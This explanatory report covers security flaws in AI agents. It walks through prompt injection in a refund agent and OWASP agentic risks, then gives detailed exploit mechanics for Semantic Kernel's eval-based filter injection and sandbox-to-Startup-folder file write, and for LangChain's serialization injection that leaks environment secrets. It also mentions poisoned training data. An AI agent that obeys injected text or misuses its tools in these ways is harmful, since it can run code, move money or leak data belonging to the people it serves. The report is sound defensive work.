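# Insecure code and insecure design in AI agents: how the flaws arise, how they are found and how they are prevented

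## How an AI agent is built and where attackers reach it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message, edit a file or run code. Because other software acts on what the model writes, an attacker who manipulates an agent can make it delete records, move money or give away a password, whereas manipulating an ordinary chatbot produces a bad answer on a screen. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that by mid-2023 tens of thousands of open-source projects had connected to language models and agent frameworks, many without basic protections.

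An agent framework, such as LangChain or Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, is a software library that connects a model to tools, memory and data. A mistake in a framework affects every agent that relies on the faulty part. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates the model from the software around it: guardrails, the "harness" that runs the agent's steps and keeps its memory, and the tools. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict. Conventional security controls are well suited to the tools and the machine they run on, and largely determine how much damage a failure does.

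### One email, step by step

An online shop might use an agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders in a database and issues refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, gives the order number and asks for a refund. Before the agent issues it, data crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and needs a check.

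1. Input. The mail server delivers the message to the agent's program. Anyone on the internet can write to the shop, so the shop controls neither the words nor, with any certainty, the sender's address.
2. Context. The framework assembles one long text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier cases and the email. Trust boundary: a stranger's words now stand beside the shop's own instructions.
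3. Model. The model processes the whole text and generates a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For this email the continuation is a request to look up the order.
4. Tool call. The request has a fixed structure: the name of a function and its arguments, in this case the order number. It is still only text, and nothing has touched the database yet.
5. Framework code. The framework parses the request, finds the function and passes the arguments to it. Trust boundary: text from the model turns into an operation on the shop's systems. The code at this point should accept only functions on an allowlist (a list of what is permitted, with all else refused) and only order numbers of the right form.
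6. Tool. The lookup function queries the database under the shop's account. Trust boundary: the query runs with the shop's authority, although a customer's email prompted it. Many agents reach their tools through separate server programs and an open protocol for the purpose, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which puts another program on the path.
7. Result. The order record returns, and the framework adds it to the context. Trust boundary: the record may include a delivery note that some customer typed at checkout, so outside text enters the context again, this time from a database that the developer probably regards as internal. The model then generates a second tool call, for the refund, and the cycle repeats until the case is finished.
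8. Memory. The agent stores a short note about the case. Trust boundary: the framework will put that note into the context of later cases, including those of other customers. An agent can go on acting on a false note long after the original email is gone, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

Security engineers also describe such a path in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a dangerous operation that the data may reach. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies these terms to agents, where an attacker needs both a way to influence the system (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). In the refund agent, the email body, the delivery note and the stored memory are sources, while the database query and the refund function are sinks. A coding agent has more sinks,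 which lecture slides from UT Austin list as the command shell, files, the network, code repositories and cloud services.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. For example, an attacker might email the refund agent about a broken lamp and add, in the tone of an internal memo, that the shop has approved refunds on five further orders, and the model may then generate five refund calls.

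Databases had a similar problem a generation ago. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and early web shops built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor who typed pieces of SQL instead of an order number could change the command and read or alter the whole database. The remedy was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's value separately. The database treats whatever fills the slot as a value, never as part of the command. David C (2025), writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, puts the peak of SQL injection around 2010 and calls it rare in websites today, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults.

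He also argues that the parallel misleads people about the fix. A database uses different mechanisms to execute commands and store values, so a programmer can keep the two apart. A language model processes everything by predicting the next token from all the text so far, so the programmer has no separate place to put the email.

Developers have tried to separate outside text from instructions by wrapping it in delimiters, or by labelling each passage with a role tag that marks it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. One explanation, from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that attacks succeed when models misidentify the role a passage belongs to. The same paper cites experiments from 2025 in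 which human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded at rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

Training helps, and most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. But OpenAI also describes an email from 2025, disguised as routine correspondence about staff records, that worked half the time in testing. A filter in front of the model does not solve this either, because detecting such an email is about as hard as detecting a lie. Training and filters lower the success rate, but a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

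Input checks work where the input has a narrow form. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in the non-profit's public catalogue of software weakness types, rates the cleaning of user input as highly effective against prompt injection. This is compatible with David C's view because the entry's example is a program that expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else. The refund agent can check an order number in the same way, but not a complaint about a lamp, which may contain any words.

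A model's output is therefore no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in its context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it, and they advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the catalogue's entry for missing checks on model output, notes a resemblance to second-order SQL injection, an older attack. In that attack, the program first stores the attacker's text without harm. Another part of the program later retrieves the text, treats it as safe because it comes from the program's own database, and pastes it into a command. Many prompt injection vulnerabilities appear to differ only in that the text passes through a model instead of a storage table.

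### Coding flaws and design flaws

A coding flaw is a single faulty operation. Suppose the refund agent's lookup function pastes the order number from the tool call into a line of SQL. An email can induce the model to write SQL in place of the number, and the database will run it. The developer may have thought the function was safe because the number comes from the model rather than a web form. A reviewer can point to the faulty line, and a parameterised query fixes it with a change to a line or two.

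A design flaw is an unsafe combination of parts that each work correctly. Suppose the lookup function is correct and the refund function pays the exact amount to the exact account specified in the tool call. If the model that reads strangers' emails can also call the refund function for any order and any sum, a persuasive email is enough to drain the company's money, even though the code has no errors. The Frontier Model Forum gives another example of an email assistant that can read messages from unknown senders, search the inbox and send mail. Together, these abilities let an attacker hide an instruction in a message that makes the assistant collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Restricting any one of the three abilities blocks the attack or limits what it can take.

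Repairing a design flaw means changing how the system is arranged. OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer service employee who can issue refunds and will eventually face a convincing liar. Companies use separate software to cap the refunds rather than rely on the employee's judgement alone. In the example agent, the payment service could refuse any refund above the price paid, send money only to the original card and pass large claims to a person. David C recommends a more general rule: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. He takes the rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent reading a customer's email could do only what the customer could do from their own account page.

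That rule is a strict form of least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access its task needs. Least privilege also limits the damage from coding flaws. If the lookup function's database account can read the orders table and do nothing else, an attacker can use the faulty SQL to read orders but not to change prices or delete customers.

### How vulnerabilities get their numbers, classes and scores

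A disclosed flaw in a public product usually receives a CVE identifier, a unique number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the programme. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that organisations with authority over a given set of products assign the numbers. They can be the product's vendor, an open-source project, a research group or a company that pays for bug reports. The list covers only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so it doesn't include a flaw that a shop finds in its own refund agent and fixes without disclosing it.

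A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in particular products, while a CWE number, from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, identifies a type of mistake. CWE-1427 covers prompts that combine outside data with the developer's directives so that the model fails to tell them apart. MITRE files it under a much older class, command injection (CWE-77). Analysts can assign CWE-1427 to real cases, but MITRE discourages them from assigning CWE-1426 and asks them to check first whether an older class describes the root cause. For example, if a program passes model output directly to a component that executes code, the right class is CWE-94, code injection. An agent flaw that begins with an injected email may therefore be recorded under a class that isn't specific to AI, and a search for the AI-specific classes will miss it.

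CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the vulnerability itself and doesn't account for how many people run the product or whether anyone is attacking it.

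NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, used to add its own score to every CVE. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer keep up. It now routinely relies on the score from the organisation that submitted the record, if there is one, and adds details to the most pressing entries first. These include flaws in software that the US federal government uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The only published score for a flaw in a young agent framework may well therefore come from the framework's vendor.

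CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue provides evidence of real attacks. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, a clear remedy such as an update, and reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. Failed attempts count as exploitation, but scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not. Federal civilian agencies must repair the listed flaws by set deadlines. The catalogue had 1,484 entries in December 2025, according to *CISA KEV Catalog Expands*, a notice from Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, UZCERT. That is small compared with the nearly 42,000 CVEs NIST processed in that year alone. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety, because victims have to notice an attack and report it.

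### A shared vocabulary for agent risks

CVE and CWE numbers describe flaws in software, so they are awkward to apply when an agent does harm using tools that work as intended. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications with contributions from more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the entries as a response to real incidents, and Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, briefly defines each one. Five of the ten entries cover most code and design flaws in agents.

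| Entry | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | An email turns "settle this complaint" into "collect other customers' addresses" |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | It refunds orders that nobody complained about |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent holds or inherits more authority than the task needs | The lookup account can also change prices |
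| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, prompt or server brings in malicious behaviour | A parcel-tracking tool returns text with hidden instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | The framework runs an argument as program code |

One attack can fall under several entries. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI05 with Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Researchers at the firm Positive Security had it browse a web page that an attacker controlled. The agent followed the text on the page and ran the attacker's commands, which escaped from the sandbox to the computer hosting it. The attack began by hijacking the agent's goal and ended in remote code execution, which means that an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine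 over a network.

### What researchers have studied so far

Academic work on agent security concentrates on that first step. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records in six databases. It sorts them by the part of the agent under attack, and a paper can count more than once. Fifty-six papers (66%) cover attacks on input, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and subtly altered images or audio. Four (4.7%) cover tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. Forty-seven papers mainly contribute an attack, while 12 offer a defence. The review found no detection method dedicated to sandbox escape.

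Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Anyone with access to a model can test an injected prompt in a single exchange, but studying code injection requires a complete agent with working tools. Early test collections also covered prompts, which led later researchers to study them too. The exact percentages are uncertain because one reviewer classified most of the papers and a second checked only 15, but a few misclassified papers would not account for a gap of 56 to four.

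The 4.7% therefore measures academic attention and is almost no guide to how common or harmful such flaws are. It also means that most knowledge of insecure agent code comes from CVE records, vendors' advisories and security firms' reports rather than academic papers. These sources often explain very well how a flaw works, because they can show the faulty function and the change that repaired it. They are poor evidence of how often flaws occur, because they include only what somebody looked for, found and chose to publish, and the publisher often sells either the product or a defence for it. Where researchers have searched systematically, they have found many flaws. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite one study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks.

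## Semantic Kernel: tool arguments from the model run as code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source agent framework, with more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. In May 2026 Microsoft described two flaws that its researchers had found in the framework and its developers had already fixed. Both occur at the fifth step of the refund example, where framework code turns text from the model into an operation on a machine. In CVE-2026-26030, the framework ran an argument from a tool call as code. In CVE-2026-25592, it let the model choose where on the machine to save a file. Either flaw could turn an injected prompt into remote code execution.

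### An ordinary search for hotels in Paris

To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers built a small agent that finds hotels. It keeps its hotel records in the In-Memory Vector Store, which holds data in the program's own memory instead of a separate database. A vector store keeps, with each record, a list of numbers that roughly represents the record's meaning, so a program can search for records similar to a query. The agent offers the model one tool, a function named `search_hotels`, which takes a city as its argument. An ordinary search runs as follows.

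1. A user types "Find hotels in Paris".
2. The model writes a tool call to `search_hotels` with the city set to Paris.
3. The framework first narrows the records to the right city. Its default filter function writes a line of Python for this purpose and pastes the city into it: `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`
4. The framework hands that line to `eval()`, a Python function that takes a piece of text and runs it as code. (A close relative, `exec()`, is behind several flaws in another product, Langflow.)
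5. The result is a small function, which the framework applies to every hotel record, keeping those for which the answer is "true".
6. The framework ranks the remaining hotels by similarity to the query and returns the best matches to the model.

In the line of Python, `lambda x:` begins an unnamed function that takes one record, called x. `x.city` fetches the record's city, and `==` tests whether it equals what follows. Because Paris is in quotation marks, Python treats it as text to compare with, not as code to run.

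### How a crafted city name changes the line

Only those quotation marks separate the value from the code, and the value can itself contain a quotation mark. This can cause an error even without an attacker. If the framework pastes in the name of the Italian town L'Aquila unaltered, the apostrophe ends the text after the L, and Python tries to read the remaining letters as code. They aren't valid Python, so the search would fail.

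An attacker can write a "city" that closes the quotation, adds an operation of their own, and ends in a way that keeps the whole line valid. Python then runs that operation with all the permissions of the agent's process. A prompt that gets the model to call the search function with this value is enough, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the function. In the demonstration, a single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. Researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for a program an attacker would want to launch.

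This flaw resembles SQL injection, except that the attacker injects Python into `eval()` instead of SQL into a database query. It is usually more dangerous, because injected Python can read files, open network connections and start other programs, while an injected database command is generally limited to what the database account allows.

The remedy is also similar to a parameterised query. A developer can write the comparison once, as `lambda x: x.city == city`, where the second `city` is a variable that holds whatever the model supplied. Semantic Kernel's version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, works similarly. According to Microsoft's documentation on vector search, developers write its filters as LINQ expressions, which use a query syntax built into the programming language.

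A copy of the Python source hosted by Morph suggests how the unsafe version came about. The shared search code accepts a filter as a lambda expression or as text, parses it, and leaves each type of store to translate it into its own query format. The in-memory store, which has no external database to query, ran the expression as Python instead.

### Why three safeguards failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that someone might inject code into a filter. Before the framework ran the line, a validator parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that lays out every name, comparison and function call in the code. The validator checked the tree in two ways, and the framework then ran the line in a restricted environment.

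The first check accepted only lambda expressions, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. The crafted line passed because the check tested only the outermost form, and the line was a single lambda expression with the harmful part in its body.

The second check was a blocklist of dangerous names such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. The list lacked several names that the researchers' exploit used, including those for loading a module and running a system command. The check also covered only two kinds of syntax, so it missed forbidden names in Python's bracket notation. The exploit didn't depend on this syntax gap, but adding the missing names to the blocklist would not have closed it.

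The restricted environment had no built-in functions, so code inside it could not call `open` directly to read a file. But every value in Python is linked to its type, and types are linked to other types. The exploit followed these links from an ordinary value to a part of Python that loads modules, without calling any built-in function.

Microsoft describes blocklists in dynamic languages such as Python as "inherently fragile", because these languages offer so many ways to express the same operation. An attacker needs only one that the blocklist misses.

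### The repair, and why an allowlist works better

The repaired version applies four restrictions to a filter before running it:

- an allowlist of syntax, which permits comparisons, and/or logic, arithmetic and fixed values;
- an allowlist of the functions that a filter may call;
- a rule that the only free-standing name in the filter is the lambda's own parameter, x in the hotel example;
- a blocklist of the attributes that lead from a value to its type and onwards.

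A hotel filter has to read a field and compare it with a value. A developer can list everything this requires without knowing anything about attacks, and that allowlist stays the same when Python gains new features. If the allowlist omits something, a legitimate filter stops working and somebody reports a bug, whereas an omission from a blocklist has no visible effect until an attacker finds it.

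The repair still relies partly on a blocklist. The CVE record, which Wazuh (2026) reproduces, links to a code change described as blocking "dangerous attribute names". Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, a security company's analysis of that change, also describes a new blocklist but no allowlist, so the allowlists may have come in separate changes. They matter because a longer blocklist alone would have the same weakness as the old one. An allowlist seems possible for attributes as well, since the fields in the store's records are known and the store could refuse everything else.

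None of the four restrictions, as Microsoft lists them, stops a value from closing its own quotation mark. If the framework still pastes the city into the line, a crafted value could presumably use the permitted comparisons and logic to change which records match. That is far less serious than launching programs, but it would matter in an agent that relied on the filter to keep customers from seeing each other's records.

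### A download helper that became a tool

The second flaw involves SessionsPythonPlugin, a Semantic Kernel component designed for safety. Agents often need to run code that the model has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and the plugin sends this code to a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it cannot access the host, the machine where the agent runs. Two helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox.

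In the .NET version, one of these helpers, `DownloadFileAsync`, carried the attribute `[KernelFunction]`, a label that tells the framework to offer the function to the model as a tool, along with a description of its arguments. Microsoft says the label was there by accident. One of the arguments was the path on the host where the function would save the downloaded file, and the function accepted any path.

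An attacker could therefore combine two tools. An injected prompt would first make the model write a malicious script inside the sandbox. A second instruction would make it download the script into the host's Startup folder. Windows runs the contents of that folder when a user signs in, so the script would then run on the host, outside the sandbox.

The sandbox worked throughout, although Microsoft calls this a sandbox escape. The code inside it never reached the host's files. `DownloadFileAsync` was part of the agent's own program, and it used the host's permissions to fetch a file and write it to disk, as its developers intended. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because a sandbox can't control what a program outside it does with the files that program takes out.

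The upload helper, which copies files from the host into the sandbox, had a related weakness in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use an injected prompt to copy passwords or login keys for other machines into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read them.

Microsoft's main fix was to delete the attribute, so the model can no longer call the download function, although a developer's own code still can. For calls from developers' code, Microsoft added a check that resolves the path to its full form and then compares it with an allowlist of directories. Resolving the path first prevents shortcuts such as "go up one folder" from disguising the destination. Microsoft also added similar protection for uploads, but developers have to switch it on.

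For developers who could not upgrade immediately, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, recommends a function invocation filter that accepts only approved file paths. A Microsoft developer blog describes such filters as code that runs each time the framework invokes a function. The filter therefore checks the path after the model has chosen it and before the function acts on it.

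### Which agents were exposed

Neither flaw affected every agent built with Semantic Kernel.

| | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Python package before 1.39.4 | .NET version before 1.71.0; OSV also lists the Python package before 1.39.3 |
| Component in use | In-Memory Vector Store behind the search plugin, with the default filter | SessionsPythonPlugin |
| What the attacker needs | A way to get text into the agent's input | The same |
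| Result | Code runs on the host during the search | A file lands on the host, and its code runs at the next sign-in |

The first flaw was in the in-memory store, which Microsoft's documentation recommends for prototypes and for work that needs high speed. The official workaround was to avoid using the store in production. A developer who had replaced the default filter function would not have exposed the hotel search in this way. The number of GitHub stars is therefore a poor guide to how many agents were vulnerable, and Microsoft's account does not include a count.

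The early CVE record for the second flaw, preserved in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), listed 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version, but the later text in NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* lists 1.71.0. Anyone who upgraded in February 2026 because of the first notice should check their version again. OSV's entry for the Python package is consistent with Microsoft's remark that the upload helper was unsafe in both languages, although the text of the advisory mentions only .NET.

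Both flaws have a critical CVSS score of 9.9, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used them in an attack. Microsoft (2026) rated exploitation of CVE-2026-26030 "unlikely" in its March advisory and reported none. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), on the other flaw, includes a February assessment by CISA. CISA found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but it rated the potential technical impact as total. Neither flaw is in the KEV catalogue, according to *CVE-2026-26030*, a page by the security company Wiz.

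Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone got in earlier. Microsoft advises operators of agents exposed to the first flaw to examine the whole period from installing a vulnerable version to replacing it. The most useful evidence is on the host, such as the agent's process starting a command line or making unexpected network connections. Operators who find such signs should replace every password and access token the agent could reach.

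### Was the model at fault?

Microsoft concludes that the fault in both cases lay in "agent architecture and tool design", and that the model worked as designed when it translated a request into a tool call. One way to test this is to remove the model and see whether the attack still works.

The first flaw can be exploited without a model. Microsoft's advisory describes an attacker sending a crafted filter string to an application that lets users submit filters over a network. The public demonstration code that Wiz describes also passes a filter straight to the library. Running the filter through `eval()` was dangerous whether a person or a model supplied the text.

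The second flaw is less clear-cut. The attack needs both the misplaced attribute and a model that follows an attacker's instructions, because a developer's own code is very unlikely to ask the download helper to put a script in the Startup folder. Microsoft could remove the attribute by deleting one line, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that never obeys an injected prompt. The conclusion is therefore most convincing as a claim about which part developers can reliably fix.

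Microsoft goes too far in saying that the model behaved "exactly as designed". Developers train models to refuse injected instructions, so a model that obeys one is not doing what it was trained to do. Microsoft also turned the vulnerable hotel finder into a public hacking challenge, in which players must get past the agent's natural-language defences as well as the code validator. A more resistant model would presumably stop some of those attempts.

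The conclusion also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a later post from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned training data and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution in coding agents. This strengthens the practical advice from May to treat every tool argument that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it, because a check on a file path works equally well whether the path comes from a malicious email or a corrupted model.

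The first flaw is an ordinary coding flaw, so "architecture" overstates it. Static analysis tools can look for this kind of path from a tool argument to `eval()`. The second is closer to a design flaw, because the download helper and the sandbox each worked correctly and became dangerous only once the model could call the helper. But a single misplaced label gave the model that access, and users could fix either flaw by upgrading, without restructuring their agents.

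### The promised follow-ups

In May, Microsoft said the next post in its series would cover similar flaws in widely used frameworks from other companies, but the next post, in June, was about another Microsoft product. Microsoft (2026) described a chain of weaknesses in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for its AutoGen framework, that let a web page opened by an agent start programs on the developer's computer. One of these weaknesses resembles the hotel search flaw, because the software took a command from a web address and ran it without checking it against an allowlist. The affected code was never part of a packaged release, so only developers who built the software from source during development were exposed. *Trained to betray* followed in November, but it deals with poisoned models rather than frameworks. As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published the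 promised findings on other companies' frameworks.

Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented 11 vulnerabilities in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, according to Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*. The frameworks were LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* gives the number as a dozen and says that the flaws can lead to remote code execution. Several are of types much older than AI agents, including path traversal, in which a crafted file path reaches outside the intended folder. These findings support Microsoft's view that the problem extends beyond Semantic Kernel, though two of the six frameworks are also Microsoft's.

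## LangChain Core: model output restored as a trusted object

LangChain Core is the Python package that the other parts of the open-source LangChain framework build on. In December 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 that could leak passwords and keys from the machine running the agent. The flaw arose where the framework saves a model's reply and later loads it, rather than where it acts on a tool call, as in Semantic Kernel.

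### Saving an object and restoring it

A running program keeps much of its data in objects. A model's reply, for instance, may be an object that holds the text, the time and the number of tokens used. Objects exist only in memory, so a program must convert one to text or another storable form before saving it to a file or sending it elsewhere. This conversion is called serialization, and reading the stored form to rebuild the object is called deserialization.

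Rebuilding an object is riskier than storing it because the stored form specifies which class (type of object) to build and with what values. Building the object runs that class's setup code, called a constructor, so anyone who can write the stored form can partly control which code runs. MITRE catalogues this weakness as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data.

LangChain serializes objects as dictionaries. Ordinary data can also be a dictionary, so LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key, `lc`. The loading functions, `load()` and `loads()`, rebuild an object from any dictionary that has this key and leave other dictionaries as plain data.

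This is safe only if ordinary data can never pass for a marked object. The usual precaution is escaping, which means altering any data that looks like a marker so that the loader treats it as data. LangChain's saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained the key `lc`, so the loader later treated them as LangChain's own objects.

### From an email to a leaked key

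If the refund agent ran on a vulnerable version of LangChain, an attack could go as follows.

1. An attacker emails the shop a complaint with an injected prompt in it.
2. The prompt influences the model's reply, including a metadata field. LangChain keeps details that accompany a reply in fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, which can hold dictionaries of any shape. One of them now contains a dictionary with the `lc` marker.
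3. The framework saves the reply, either because the agent streams its progress to a screen or because it keeps a message history. The saving function doesn't escape the dictionary.
4. The framework loads the reply, finds the marker and treats the dictionary as a saved object.
5. The dictionary asks for a secret by name, and the loader replaces it with the secret's value.

The last step used a feature meant to keep secrets out of saved objects. Developers often store passwords and API keys (which identify a program to a paid service) outside the source code in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. When LangChain saves a connection to a model service, it replaces the key with a placeholder containing the variable's name, and the loader later fills in the value. Before the patch, a setting called `secrets_from_env` enabled this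 lookup by default. The loader did not check whether the variable had anything to do with the object, so an attacker could request any variable whose name they could guess.

The attacker may then obtain the secret if the application displays the restored message or puts it back into the model's context. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher Yarden Porat reported the flaw, also found a way for an attacker to obtain the secret without seeing a reply. One class that the loader was allowed to build, a connector to Amazon's Bedrock model service, sends a web request as soon as it is created. An attacker could choose where the request goes and have the loader include a secret in it.

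LangChain's advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database entry *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (GCVE, 2025), calls model metadata the most common attack route. Its demonstration starts with the crafted dictionary already in the program. This proves the flaw in saving and loading, but does not show how often an injected prompt would get a given model to produce such a dictionary in the right field.

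### What the loader's allowlist did and did not prevent

The loader already had an allowlist that restricted it to classes from LangChain's own packages and certain partner packages. Allowlists were a large part of the repair in Semantic Kernel, but this one did not stop secrets from leaking. It admitted classes because they came from a trusted package, and a class from a trusted package can still do harm when an attacker chooses its settings. Most of the allowed classes were harmless, and Cyata had to search for the exceptions.

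Nobody has shown that loading alone can run an attacker's code. The nearest route goes through `PromptTemplate`, a permitted class that can use the Jinja2 template language. Filling in a Jinja2 template can run Python code, but the application has to do so separately, after loading. Cyata suspects a direct route exists but has not confirmed one. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* nevertheless says the flaw lets remote attackers "achieve arbitrary code execution", which goes beyond this evidence.

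The severity ratings fit a leak better than full control of a machine. The published score of 9.3 assumes a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no effect on availability, whereas an attacker with full control could also destroy data and stop the service. NIST made the same three judgements in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* but did not count any damage beyond the vulnerable component, which lowers the score to 8.2, as Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) shows. In an assessment from the day after disclosure, included in the CVE record at GCVE, CISA noted demonstration code but no attacks, rated the technical impact as partial and judged the attack easy to automate.

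### Why nobody noticed for two and a half years

Porat began with the loading functions, where auditors usually start because dangerous operations happen there. Crafted text could leak secrets through these functions if an attacker had a way to deliver it. The saving functions provided that way, but they contained no faulty line to find. Cyata described the bug as "the absence of code". A reviewer can search a program for every call to a risky function, but to notice a missing step they must already know that it belongs there. Automated analysers have the same difficulty.

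The code also looked safe from the loading side, because an application that loads only what it has saved itself appears to have no untrusted input. Second-order SQL injection relies on the same assumption.

Researchers had examined LangChain's tools and integrations at length but had published little about Core. Low rewards may also have discouraged long audits. LangChain paid Porat $4,000, but its earlier rewards had not exceeded $125.

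### Twelve affected uses

The advisory lists 12 ways in which an application could be vulnerable.

| Use | Affected parts |
|---|---|
| Streaming and logging | `astream_events` version 1; `astream_log` |
| Conversation records | `RunnableWithMessageHistory`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |
| Stored documents and cached replies | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with byte stores; `create_lc_store` and `create_kv_docstore`; caches in the `langchain-community` package |
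| Shared prompts and evaluation | `hub.pull`; `StringRunEvaluatorChain` |
| Direct calls by a developer | Saving untrusted data and then loading it; loading untrusted data directly |

Several of these are routine features, so a developer could be exposed without calling a loading function. Cyata cites about 847 million total downloads of LangChain by late December 2025, including 98 million in the previous month. The Hacker News (2026) reported 52 million downloads of LangChain, 23 million of LangChain Core and 9 million of LangGraph, a companion library, in a single week in March 2026. The number of vulnerable applications was certainly far smaller, because automated build systems may download a package every time they run and many applications use none of the affected features. However, some teams have LangChain installed without knowing it because another library depends on it.

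### The patch and its sequel

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain Core. The saving functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains `lc`, and the loader unwraps it as plain data. This protects streaming and message history, where the framework does both the saving and the loading. It does nothing for an application that fetches a prompt somebody else has published, because the attacker can write the saved form by hand and never use LangChain's saving functions. The patch therefore also changed three defaults in the loader:

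- a narrower allowlist of classes, which developers can extend by naming the ones they need;
- no lookup of secrets in environment variables;
- no Jinja2 templates.

Developers can reverse the last two for data they trust. Whatever the settings, it makes sense to give the agent's process only the secrets it uses, since a loader can't reveal secrets the process doesn't have.

The repair was incomplete. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) describes a second flaw from May 2026, CVE-2026-44843, with a score of 8.2. The older streaming and message-history functions still loaded data with the widest allowlist. An attacker could send a dictionary that LangChain restored as a message, perhaps one that appeared to come from the system. The agent might then keep the message in its history and act on it in later turns. The attack required an application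 that accepted structured input from outside and passed it on unchecked, so applications that reduce each request to plain text were unlikely to be at risk. Porat also found that some crafted dictionaries could avoid the new escaping, because the check for LangChain's own secret placeholders was faulty. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, so anyone who last upgraded in December 2025 needs to upgrade again. It also began to retire the old functions.

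### The same omission in JavaScript

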